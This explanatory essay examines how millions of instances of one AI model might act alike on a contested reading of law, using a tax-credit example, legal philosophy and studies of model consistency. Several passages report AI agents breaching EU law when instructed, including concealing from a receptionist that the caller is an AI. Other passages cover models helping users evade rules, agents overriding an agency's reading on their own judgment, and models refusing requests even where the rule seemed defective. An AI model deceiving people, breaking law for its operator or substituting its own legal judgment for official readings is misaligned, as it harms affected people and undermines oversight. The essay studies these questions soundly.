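# Correlated noncompliance: when one AI model's reading of the law is acted on by millions of instances

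## What is correlated noncompliance, and why would it matter?

Correlated noncompliance occurs when many running copies of an AI model depart from the official interpretation of a law because of a common cause, so that they depart together or not at all. The subject lies between legal philosophy, where writers have long asked when a citizen may act on a personal reading of a disputed law, and newer research on how to build AI systems that obey the law. People who break a disputed law on principle are usually few, and they differ in which laws they break and why. A widely used AI model, by contrast, could apply a single reading in millions of cases before any court had ruled on it.

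### Doubtful laws and those who break them

A law is doubtful when its validity or meaning is open to reasonable dispute and the courts have not yet settled the question. The standard classroom example, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart devised in the 1950s, is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but until a court rules, a lawyer could argue in good faith either that an electric scooter is one or that it isn't. A law's validity can also be in doubt, as with a statute that may violate the constitution.

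The official reading of a law is the interpretation given by the court or agency in charge of it. If the city's parks department posts a notice that scooters count as vehicles, that is the official reading for now, though a judge may later reject it.

Principled noncompliance means acting against the official reading of a law because one sincerely believes that reading is wrong, and not merely for gain. An example is a commuter who studies the ordinance, concludes that the department has misread it, and therefore rides through the park. If a courier rides through to save ten minutes, his noncompliance isn't principled, even if he can recite the commuter's argument when a ranger stops him.

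This overlaps with civil disobedience but isn't the same. In the passage reproduced as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, the philosopher John Rawls held that civilly disobedient people are "not simply presenting a test case", because they are prepared to oppose the statute even if the courts uphold it. A test case is a lawsuit or prosecution that gets a court to resolve doubt about a law. The legal scholar Frances Olsen writes that when a law is unconstitutional, violating it may be an effective way to get the issue before the courts. A commuter who would stop riding if she lost her case is doing something milder than what Rawls described.

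An instance is one running copy of an AI model, working on one task for one user. When ten thousand scooter riders each ask the same model for a route across town, ten thousand instances plan the routes. An interpretive policy is a model's stable tendency to read a kind of law in a certain way and to act on that reading. A model that tends to read "vehicle" to mean "motor car" would send all ten thousand riders through the park, regardless of what notice the department had posted.

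Designers can choose a policy for how a model interprets the law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) include interpretive method among the decisions that someone has to make when aligning an AI system with the law. Their options include textualism, which keeps to the wording of a rule, and purposivism, which looks to its aim. A policy might also emerge from training without anyone choosing it. The argument depends heavily on how closely the instances of one model agree, which is an empirical question.

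The dispute over AI models concerns noncompliance that is both correlated and principled, though either property can occur without the other. If a programming error drops a line from every tax return, the noncompliance is correlated because it has a common cause, but no one acted out of conviction. Two men who refuse military service for unrelated religious reasons act on principle, but nothing links their decisions.

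### Dworkin's case for leniency

The best-known argument for leniency toward people who act on their own reading of a doubtful law comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience* (June 1968, reprinted 1989), published during the Vietnam War. Dworkin rejected the view that the government must prosecute draft resisters simply because it believes they have committed a crime. He pointed out that prosecutors in the United States have discretion over whom to charge. He argued that the resisters acted from better motives than greed or a wish to subvert the government, and that society would lose some of its most loyal and law-respecting citizens by punishing them. Above all, he argued, the validity of the draft law was unclear, so it was hard to say that people who followed their own judgment were behaving unfairly.

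Dworkin also thought that the legal system gains from such people. A citizen facing a doubtful law can assume it is valid and obey, follow his own judgment until a court rules against him, or persist even after that. If everyone took the first course, Dworkin argued, society would lose its chief means of challenging the law on moral grounds. Disobedience also gives courts arguments to weigh about whether doubtful laws are valid.

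Dworkin did not extend this leniency to everyone. It rests on a distinction he draws in the essay extracted in The New York Review's *Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013)*. Society cannot endure if it tolerates all disobedience, but it does not follow, and no evidence suggests, that it will collapse if it tolerates some. He later wrote that the government should do what it can, consistent with its other policies, to accommodate people who reasonably judge a law invalid. Both statements allow the number of people disobeying to matter. An official who can overlook a few hundred resisters may be unable to overlook a few million, and Dworkin had no reason to consider a case in which a single decision would produce the few million.

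### Law-following AI

Dworkin's resisters made up their own minds, whereas a company's training decisions shape an AI system's disposition to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that designers build AI agents to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. An AI agent is a system that carries out computer tasks for a person or organisation, its "principal". The agent should be loyal to its principal, but only within the bounds of the law. They call an agent without that restraint an "AI henchman". They worry most about governments that fill their offices with AI henchmen, because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from being held accountable for lawless acts afterwards.

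O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already reason about statutes and case law in ordinary language, so agents no longer depend on engineers translating a few legal rules into code, as earlier writers tended to imagine. They do not want agents to obey every law. They consider murder and violations of the Constitution far more serious than jaywalking, and think a duty to follow every law might be too burdensome.

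Correlated noncompliance can arise even when an AI model is trained to follow the law. Such a model needs some way to decide what an unclear statute means, and its reading may differ from the authorities' reading. If its designers teach it to give the statute more weight than an agency's guidance, it will sometimes act against the guidance because of that training.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide whether an action is likely to violate the law. It could rely on its own considered judgment, but that could sometimes produce "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and they warn that an agent prone to acting on these could seriously endanger the stability of the legal order. They find it more intuitively appealing to have the agent predict how a court would decide, which ties its conduct to a human institution with the authority to settle the matter. American federal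 judges do something similar when they apply state law and have to predict how the state's highest court would rule.

Having an agent predict how courts would rule also has problems. Many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to ever come before a court, so the agent would have no ruling to predict. When it forecasts an outcome, the agent must also not count on its own ability to bribe a judge or hide evidence. And if it expects a court to reject an agency's interpretation, it has a reason to depart from that interpretation and act against the agency today.

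Their seventh question is how rigorously such an agent should follow the law, that is, when it should be capable of actions it predicts may be unlawful. They write that it probably should sometimes be capable of them, at least for some laws. Society does not generally expect perfect compliance with every law, partly because it can be hard to foresee how a rule applies to particular facts. Citing the legal scholar Bart Custers, they add that "some amount of disobedience is likely necessary for the evolution of legal systems".

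These two passages are compatible because an agent that readily acts on eccentric conclusions could unsettle the law even if the law needs some disobedience. O'Keefe and colleagues do not estimate how much disobedience the law needs or decide whether AI agents should engage in any. Neither passage's argument depends on how many agents share a conclusion.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records the discussions of more than forty scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025. In it, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should be a textualist or a purposivist, and how it should resolve trade-offs that a rule makes between, for instance, consumers and corporations. They observe that, whatever designers choose, society has to be comfortable with the "automatic, large-scale execution of such choices". A model that favours textualism applies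 that preference wherever it is used, whereas a judge who favours it decides only the cases on one docket.

### The reach of one model

Instances of one model could already be acting on the same reading of the law in a great many places. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, and Google had reported more than 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app.

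Many of these people only want an answer, which breaks no law until somebody acts on it. Personal agents are closer to the problem because they act through the accounts that a user connects to them. OpenAI launched an early one, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. It could browse websites, fill in forms and, with the user's permission, make purchases.

A company's user count is only a rough guide to how widely one model's reading of the law is acted on. The count can overstate that reach, because the company may serve several models at once and most tasks raise no doubtful question of law. It can also understate it, because one user can run many instances and other companies build products on the same models.

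### Ten million tax returns

Suppose a legislature has given each qualifying person a $500 tax credit for "training necessary to a worker's occupation". The tax agency has published guidance that counts only training ordered by an employer, but the statute doesn't mention employers. Tax lawyers disagree about whether the agency is right, and no court has ruled.

In this example, an AI tax assistant built on a single model prepares 10 million returns this year for people who paid for a course on their own initiative. Real taxpayers would differ, but the example assumes these are alike in every relevant way so that only the legal question remains. On each return, the assistant must either claim the $500 or leave it out.

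Some human preparers might defer to the agency while others claimed the credit, so their clients would file a mixture of returns. If the 10 million instances share one interpretive policy, the agency receives either no claims or 10 million claims worth $5 billion. The outcome depends on how the designers settled the fourth question of O'Keefe and colleagues. An assistant that defers to the agency leaves the credit out. One that relies on its own judgment claims the credit if it finds the taxpayers' reading better, and one that predicts court rulings claims it if it expects the taxpayers to win.

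Nobody can tell from a return whether the claim rests on principle. The taxpayer is $500 better off either way, and a company whose assistant finds larger refunds will probably attract customers. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize the general problem and want some way to distinguish a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation from a mere rationalization. One rough check is whether the model interprets the law by the same method when the result costs its user money. Suppose this model does, so its noncompliance counts as principled.

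One response to the example is that the 10 million claims threaten legal order, because a private company's product has replaced the agency's reading with its own across a whole country in one filing season, without any court's approval. If the reading is mistaken, every one of those returns contains the mistake. The claims may also exceed the agency's enforcement capacity, the number of violations it can examine and sanction in a given period. They also add to the total amount of disobedience, which Rawls thought a just society had reason to limit. Dworkin asked officials to tolerate some disobedience, but a policy that covers every affected customer seems closer to total disobedience.

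The rival answer is that the claims are an efficient test of the law. Few people would hire a lawyer over $500, so a mistaken official reading could stand for years while taxpayers lost money that the legislature meant them to keep. On this view, the uniformity that alarms the other side is an advantage, because all ten million claims raise the same question and a single ruling could answer it for everyone. The court would also hear the argument that Dworkin wanted it to hear, without waiting for a taxpayer stubborn enough to bring it.

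## Do millions of instances of one model really read the law alike?

Both responses to the tax example assume that ten million instances of the assistant would make the same choice. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption. Instances of one model usually agree when given an identical question, but they agree less when users word it differently or businesses add their own instructions. Almost no one has tested agents that must decide on their own how to act when the law is unclear.

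### Why instances should agree

A language model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Every instance runs on the same weights, so two instances that receive the same text compute almost the same probabilities for each word of the answer. The developer also trains the model towards a single specification, a document that describes how it should behave, so whatever the specification implies about doubtful laws affects every instance. Two human tax preparers have no comparable link, since they studied under different teachers and one may have lost an audit over this same credit.

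Irrelevant facts may also affect a model's decisions less than a person's. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an experiment in which the law professor Eric Posner and his collaborators compared decisions in a war crimes case with sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The defendant's character influenced human judges at the margins, but the AI models applied the rule regardless. A tax assistant that behaved the same way would treat a struggling parent and a millionaire alike if both had paid for the same course.

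Other factors also make instances differ. A model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word. Operators, the businesses that build products on the model, can add standing instructions. One instance may retrieve last week's court ruling while another doesn't have it. Businesses can also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and developers regularly release new versions.

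Random sampling affects each instance separately, but most of the other influences act on whole groups. Every customer of one operator gets the same instructions, and everyone on one version gets the same weights. These influences would split the ten million returns into a few large, fairly uniform blocks, so the returns would reflect far fewer than ten million independent readings of the law.

### Asking the same question again

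The simplest test is to ask a model the same question many times. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from US federal appeals court decisions in which a judge had dissented, so each question had a respectable argument on both sides. They changed the names because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. Then they asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times per model with the temperature at 0.

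A question counted as unstable if even one of 20 runs gave a different answer. By that measure, Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, nearly all the runs agreed on a disproportionate share of the unstable questions. A legal expert who compared opposing answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them, only different weight given to the same arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme couldn't establish why answers vary even at temperature 0, but they suspect small differences in how servers order and round their calculations.

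Those models are about two years old, and it isn't clear that current ones are more consistent on legal questions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) ran a test of persuasion in online arguments three times on each of eight models. Any two runs of GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict at least 92.8% of the time, and the much older GPT-4o-mini was slightly more consistent. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when runs agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, much like the correlation ρ. Kappa ranged from 0.739 to 0.900 for seven models and was 0.438 for the eighth, MiniMax-M2.5.

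Small differences between runs would barely change the result in the tax example. If the assistant claimed the credit in 19 runs out of 20, the agency would receive 9.5 million claims instead of 10 million. Even at 14 runs out of 20, it would receive 7 million, and one company's training would still have set that proportion for the whole country.

### Changing the words

Real users don't send identical text. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance claims, each worded in nine ways. Every scenario depended on the ordinary meaning of a term such as "accessory". Some changes in wording were slight, such as swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". In others, the researchers asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, which people also find confusing.

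Only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same verdict under at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. The other models were openly available, many were small, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages, so a finished product of 2026 may well be more consistent.

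The same experiment suggests how far extra training can shift a reading. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters found the policyholder covered in 80 of the 138 scenarios. The version with instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on sample requests and good answers, found coverage in none. For the 70-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning raised the number from 28 to 59. Two businesses that fine-tune the same base model could therefore end up with agents that read a term in opposite ways. Perfect consistency also doesn't always indicate a considered reading. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios, apparently without regard to the facts.

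*JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as they graded requests of other kinds, and compared how well each model agreed with itself when the wording changed and when nothing did. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the worst affected and by 0.057 on the next. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a model can become more repeatable while becoming more sensitive to wording, or the reverse. So a developer who finds that a model always answers the same request the same way can't conclude that ten million differently worded requests would all get the same reading.

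A dedicated tax product would probably remove much of this variation, because its software could put every customer's details into a standard request to the model. People who describe their taxes to a general-purpose agent in their own words can expect more varied treatment.

### Telling a model how to interpret

An operator can also instruct a model to use a particular method of interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such instructions. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five open models from three developers judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

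They measured disagreement by Shannon entropy. If P(y) is the share of judges who return verdict y in a given case, the disagreement is

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

With five judges giving yes-or-no verdicts, D is 0 when they all agree, about 0.72 bits when they split four to one, and about 0.97 bits when they split three to two. At least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules, and in more than 85% for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

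He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told the judges to follow one of twelve interpretive strategies, most of them adapted from the canons lawyers use to read statutes. One strategy was to read the rule narrowly, as textualists do, and another was to read it broadly, as purposivists do. On all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. How much the strategies reduced disagreement varied by rule, and for some rules only a few of them helped. Without a strategy, all five models leaned on average towards the broad reading.

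These were rules for chatbots, and the disagreement was between different models. Still, changing only the instructed method of interpretation could change the verdict. Two tax firms using the same assistant could give their customers different readings of the same law if one firm asked for textualism and the other for purposivism. A developer who wanted more uniformity could get some of it by prescribing a method.

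### Refusing to help break a rule

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied noncompliance more directly by testing whether models help users get around rules that don't deserve obedience. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help in evading rules imposed by authorities ranging from national governments to landlords. In most cases the rule was defective in one of four ways: the authority had no right to impose it, its content was indefensible, the authority applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The remaining cases were controls with sound rules.

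The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, at temperature 0 and without a system prompt, which would hold an operator's standing instructions. They used GPT-5.4 to classify the responses and withheld the name of the model that wrote each one. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the classifications and almost always agreed with GPT-5.4 about whether a response had helped.

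The models declined 75.4% of the requests to evade defective rules. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with only 4.2% of the controls, so they did distinguish between the two to some extent. Danger doesn't fully explain the refusals, because the models still declined 59.6% of the requests that called for no independently dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed why the rule might not deserve compliance. The human reviewers thought GPT-5.4 credited models with such discussion too readily, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, a model can apparently recognise a good objection to a rule and still refuse to help.

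Help rates differed greatly between developers, from 7.7% for a small version of GPT-5.4 to 58.0% for Grok 4. Grok 4 also helped with a third of the controls, so it was generally more permissive, not more discerning. Five configurations of GPT-5.4, which differed in size and in whether they reasoned at length before answering, all had help rates between 7.7% and 10.8%.

That narrow range suggests but doesn't establish that the five configurations helped with the same requests. Two models that each help with one request in ten must agree on at least 80% of requests, because both refuse so often. If they chose which requests to help with independently, they would agree on 82%. Calculating ρ would require comparing their answers request by request.

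The settings also suppressed most sources of variation between instances. Temperature 0 removes nearly all the randomness, an empty system prompt removes the operator's instructions, and each request came in only one wording. Pattison and colleagues measured help given to a user, which is different from an agent's own legal conduct. They also discarded any case in which a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule, so they would have excluded a doubtful law like the one behind the tax credit.

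### Agents that break the law on instruction

The Aithos Foundation tested how agents themselves behave. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) describes LARA, its testbed, which places an agent in a simulated European business and lets it send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. Each of the ten initial scenarios contains instructions that might be harmless elsewhere but would here require the agent to violate the EU's AI Act or its data protection regulation. In one, an executive asks for a dental appointment and tells the agent to hide from the receptionist that it is an AI.

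Compliance with the law ranged from 14% to 56% across eighteen models. The researchers then told the agents to follow EU law and gave them the statutory text and worked examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

Readers of the post objected that the operator's instructions required the illegal act, so the title made the agents sound more lawless than they were. The objection is fair, and it limits what LARA shows about principled noncompliance, because an agent that conceals what it is at an executive's request hasn't acted on a view about the AI Act. Its noncompliance could still be correlated. If a popular model tends to obey such requests, thousands of businesses using it could breach the same provision.

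These agents seem much less law-abiding than the chatbots in *Blind Refusal*. One possible reason is that the chatbot users openly asked to get around a rule, while the tasks in LARA looked ordinary and were illegal only because of the circumstances. How a request is worded may matter as much as what the law says. An assistant that would refuse to "get around the tax agency's guidance" to claim a credit might claim it when a customer asked it to "find every deduction and credit I qualify for".

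### Models from different companies

Even if instances of one model agree, models from competing companies might still differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so variety may be shrinking as models improve.

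Later studies directly report how strongly models' errors correlate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge relations between sentences, such as whether one follows from or contradicts another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine verdicts worth about two independent ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one such method, errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. A model from a second company therefore added only a little independence.

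Legal questions show a similar pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. How similarly two models answered was related more to their ability than to which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, on two-thirds of the questions, some models were right and others wrong. All 15 missed a question about when criminal law begins to protect a life, on which legal doctrine is divided.

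A shared mistake differs somewhat from a shared reading of doubtful law, where nobody yet knows the correct answer. The split appeals in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment are a better guide to shared readings. Any two of their three models agreed in 70% to 79% of answers, but each matched the court's decision only about half the time. The models may have agreed because their training was similar, or because the summaries used in the experiment favoured one side.

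A study of the Thai bar examination comes closer still, because it involves a gap in an official text. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers under the official grading regulation. Their marks were similar where the regulation settled how to mark an answer. But the regulation doesn't specify how to mark an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. Two examiners gave such answers between 6 and 8 out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2.

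Of the 26 models, 22, including large and small models from many companies, gave marks in or near the range of the two more generous examiners. None of the 26 reproduced the stricter reading. Only three answers raised the problem directly, so the result needs repeating on a much larger scale. If it holds up, models from competing companies may converge on one reading where qualified people disagree, and a defensible minority view could disappear from practice without anyone rejecting it.

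*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives a structural reason to expect AI agents to read the law alike. Agents that write, interpret or enforce law will probably run on a handful of base models, because the leading models perform so much better than the rest. Every agent inherits the legal values and quirks of its base model, so an agent that drafts legislation and another that writes judicial opinions may share both. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which the actions of apparently different agents are highly correlated and the doctrine they produce is biased and brittle.

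Kolt writes about agents that make law, but the argument also applies to agents that act under it. If the tax agency used the assistant's base model to draft its guidance, the agency and the assistant might agree more often, which would mean less noncompliance, but a shared mistake would be harder to notice. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than Kolt's term suggests. Models from different companies make errors that are correlated but far from identical, and the Llama results suggest that extra training can overturn a base model's reading.

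### Estimates of ρ

No one has published a value of ρ for instances of a current model acting on a doubtful law. The nearest figures for a single model are the Fleiss' kappas of roughly 0.74 to 0.90, which come from identical questions about persuasion. Varied wording and different operators would probably lower them, but nobody has measured by how much for current models and legal questions. The average correlations of 0.26 to 0.39 between different companies' models are for errors on non-legal tasks. The Colombian and Thai results suggest that agreement on some legal questions is stronger, but they can't be converted directly into ρ.

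A single measure of agreement for each model would be misleading, because instances will agree closely on questions where the model strongly favors one reading and disagree where it gives competing readings similar weight. A developer would therefore have to test the tax credit separately.

Where researchers have measured models responding uniformly to rules, the models were mostly refusing to help break them. None of these experiments has shown instances departing together from an official reading because they shared a view of the law. If the tax assistant behaved like the GPT-5.4 configurations, it might well defer to the agency and leave the credit off nearly all ten million returns.

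## What does correlation change in the numbers?

So far the tax example has had only two possible outcomes, no claims or 10 million, because every instance shared one interpretive policy. Now suppose nobody outside the company knows how the assistant will read the statute, and a tax official estimates a 1% chance that any given return claims the disputed credit. With 10 million returns, the official should expect 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 claims, costing $50 million. The expected total is the same whether the instances decide independently or all decide the same way, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

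### The same average with a different spread

Correlation affects how far the actual number may stray from 100,000. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected value, or its square root, the standard deviation. If each of n returns has a chance p of claiming the credit, and any two returns have correlation ρ, then

Variance = n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single return, counted as 1 if it claims the credit and 0 if it doesn't. Here it is 0.0099, and multiplying it by n gives 99,000, the variance of the total if the returns are uncorrelated. The bracket adds the effect of correlation. Each return is correlated with n − 1 others, and each of those correlations adds ρ times the variance of a single return.

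| Correlation (ρ) | Expected claims | Standard deviation in claims | Standard deviation in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | about 315 | about $157,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | about 99,500 | about $49.7 million |
| 1 | 100,000 | about 995,000 | about $497 million |

At ρ = 0 the agency could plan its year around the forecast, since the count would almost certainly fall between 99,000 and 101,000. At ρ = 1 there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10 million claims worth $5 billion, so the count could never equal the expected 100,000.

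One way to picture the middle row is to imagine that training first fixes the share of returns on which the assistant will claim the credit, and that each return is then a separate draw at that share. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, uses a standard version of this two-step model, in which the unknown share follows a beta distribution. Applied to the tax returns with ρ = 0.01, this version gives about a 5% chance of more than 300,000 claims and a 0.6% chance of more than 500,000.

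A correlation of 0.01 has little effect among 50 returns, where the bracket equals 1.49 and the standard deviation rises by only 22%, but among 10 million returns the bracket is about 100,000.

Increasing the number of returns to 100 million would cut the standard deviation from 0.3% to 0.1% of the expected count if decisions were independent. At ρ = 0.01, it would stay at about 99.5%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a related result for AI agents that share a foundation model: the average loss in the worst cases stays above a floor, however many agents there are. The paper's parameters are illustrative, so the result describes the structure of the risk and doesn't estimate its size.

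### When a wider spread does more harm

If harm grows in proportion to violations, correlation does not change expected harm. For example, if each claim costs the treasury $500 and does no other damage, the expected loss is $50 million in every row of the table.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to losses in different parts of society. Expected losses still add up when the losses are dependent, although dependence can change the chance that severe losses happen together. Causal interactions, however, may change the losses themselves. In the tax example, human preparers might see the assistant's claims go through and start making the same claim for their own clients. The expected number would then rise because of one group's influence on another rather than because of correlation.

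Interaction between decisions can also lower their quality. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models employers who hire from the same pool of candidates. When all of them adopt the same algorithm, the average quality of the people hired can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method and no sudden shock occurs. Taxpayers don't normally compete this way, but they would if the legislature capped the total paid in credits.

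The spread of outcomes matters when harm begins only above a threshold. Suppose the treasury has set aside $100 million for the credit, enough for 200,000 claims, and must borrow at short notice to pay for any more. If decisions were independent, it would almost never have to borrow. In the two-step model with ρ = 0.01, the probability of borrowing would be about 14%, and the expected shortfall, averaged over all outcomes, would be about $6.7 million. At ρ = 1, the probability would be only 1%, but any shortfall would be $4.9 billion, so the expected shortfall would be $49 million.

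So a shortfall is most likely when correlation is slight, but its expected size is largest when correlation is complete. If exceeding the reserve did the same harm whatever the amount, such as by forcing an emergency session of the legislature, slight correlation would be worse than complete correlation. If the harm grew with every dollar borrowed, complete correlation would be worst.

Correlation can even reduce harm. If the reserve were only $25 million, enough for 50,000 claims, independent decisions would almost always exhaust it, while perfectly correlated decisions would do so 1% of the time. More generally, correlation raises expected harm when harm grows faster than the number of violations, and lowers it when the first violations cause most of the harm. Anyone who objects to correlated noncompliance therefore has to identify a harm that grows faster than the number of violations.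 For a legal system, the most important candidate is probably overloaded enforcement.

Insurers call this problem accumulation risk. An insurer can cover many separate losses but may fail if they all happen at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three foundation model providers with 80% of the market, any one of which could accidentally introduce a flaw that quickly reaches every application built on its models. A policy for interpreting the law could spread the same way, even if it isn't flawed.

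### What ten million judgments are worth

The calculations so far apply whether the taxpayers' reading is right or wrong. But 10 million instances that favour a reading might also seem to be good evidence for it, as 10 million lawyers would be. How good depends on the effective number of judgments, which follows from the variance formula:

Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is the number of independent judgments whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated ones. For the tax returns at ρ = 0.01, it is 10,000,000 divided by about 100,000, or roughly 100. It can't exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many instances the company adds. With the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine models, the limit is about 2.6. At ρ = 1, any number of instances is equivalent to one independent judgment.

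The classic argument for counting judgments is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and their votes are independent, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance approaches certainty as it grows.

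If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, on average about 61 of them will vote for the correct answer, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 98% of the time. If the judges are instead 101 copies of one such judge, the vote is always 101 to 0, and the majority is right 60% of the time.

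The instances in the tax example never confer, but that doesn't make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that voters who have no influence on one another can still make the same mistakes because of a common cause, such as shared evidence or a shared method. Instances of one model share the same weights, which are an unusually strong common cause.

*Unanimously Bullish* provides a real case close to the 60% example. Its three language models were each right in about 60% of their predictions. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right only 59.9% of the time. The estimated correlation was 0.96, which made the three votes worth 1.03 independent votes.

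### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement is stronger evidence for a reading of the law when it would be less likely if that reading were wrong. Ten independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would all vote for the correct answer in about 0.6% of cases and for the wrong one in about 0.01%, so their unanimous votes would be right about 98% of the time. Ten identical copies of a model agree whether they are right or wrong, so consulting the other nine adds no evidence to the first one's opinion.

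Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user who sees only the verdicts can't distinguish a panel that is unanimously right from one that is unanimously wrong. They also show that independent advisers with imperfect accuracy should usually disagree. If ten judges of moderate ability never split on hard questions, there is reason to suspect a common cause. Similarly, 10 million identical claims give a tax official more information about the assistant that produced them than about the statute.

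Even among different models, unanimous answers are less reliable than they would be if the models made errors independently. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independence would predict 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. On the Colombian law questions, Manrique and colleagues found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Voting can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations checking product labels was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but did better than any of its members.

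Human judges aren't independent either, so it would be unfair to compare the assistant with Condorcet's ideal. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who see the same evidence and interpret it separately. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror may draw the same wrong conclusion. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which is normally below 1. Judges who read the same badly drafted statute are in a similar position, but they interpret it separately, so a larger bench can correct one judge's misreading. Adding copies of one model can't correct the model's misreading, because every copy shares it.

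In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) likewise object that arguments against using a single algorithm tend to assume that the alternatives are more independent than they are, since people share a culture and biases, and different algorithms often learn from overlapping data. They accept that diverse decision-makers usually bring more information than one ordinary algorithm, but show that a single algorithm can pool that information. In their hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged many independent estimates chose slightly better candidates than firms using those estimates separately. An assistant's reading of the law could become more reliable in the same way if its developers consulted many independent lawyers before settling on it, but running 10 million instances afterwards would not make it any more reliable.

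### Limits of the model

The effective number of judgments describes how much an average varies, but it doesn't by itself show how accurate a majority is. Suppose a model's instances are right 55% of the time on half of all questions and 65% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 60%, and ρ is about 0.01. A majority of millions would still be right almost every time, because the instances are better than chance on every question.

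Now suppose they are right 45% of the time on a tenth of the questions and about 61.7% on the rest. Average accuracy and ρ are the same as before, but the majority vote of a very large group would be wrong on the whole misleading tenth. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that shared causes put a floor under a majority's error rate exactly when they can push its members' accuracy below chance. That is a serious possibility for doubtful laws, where a natural reading may not be the one a high court eventually adopts.

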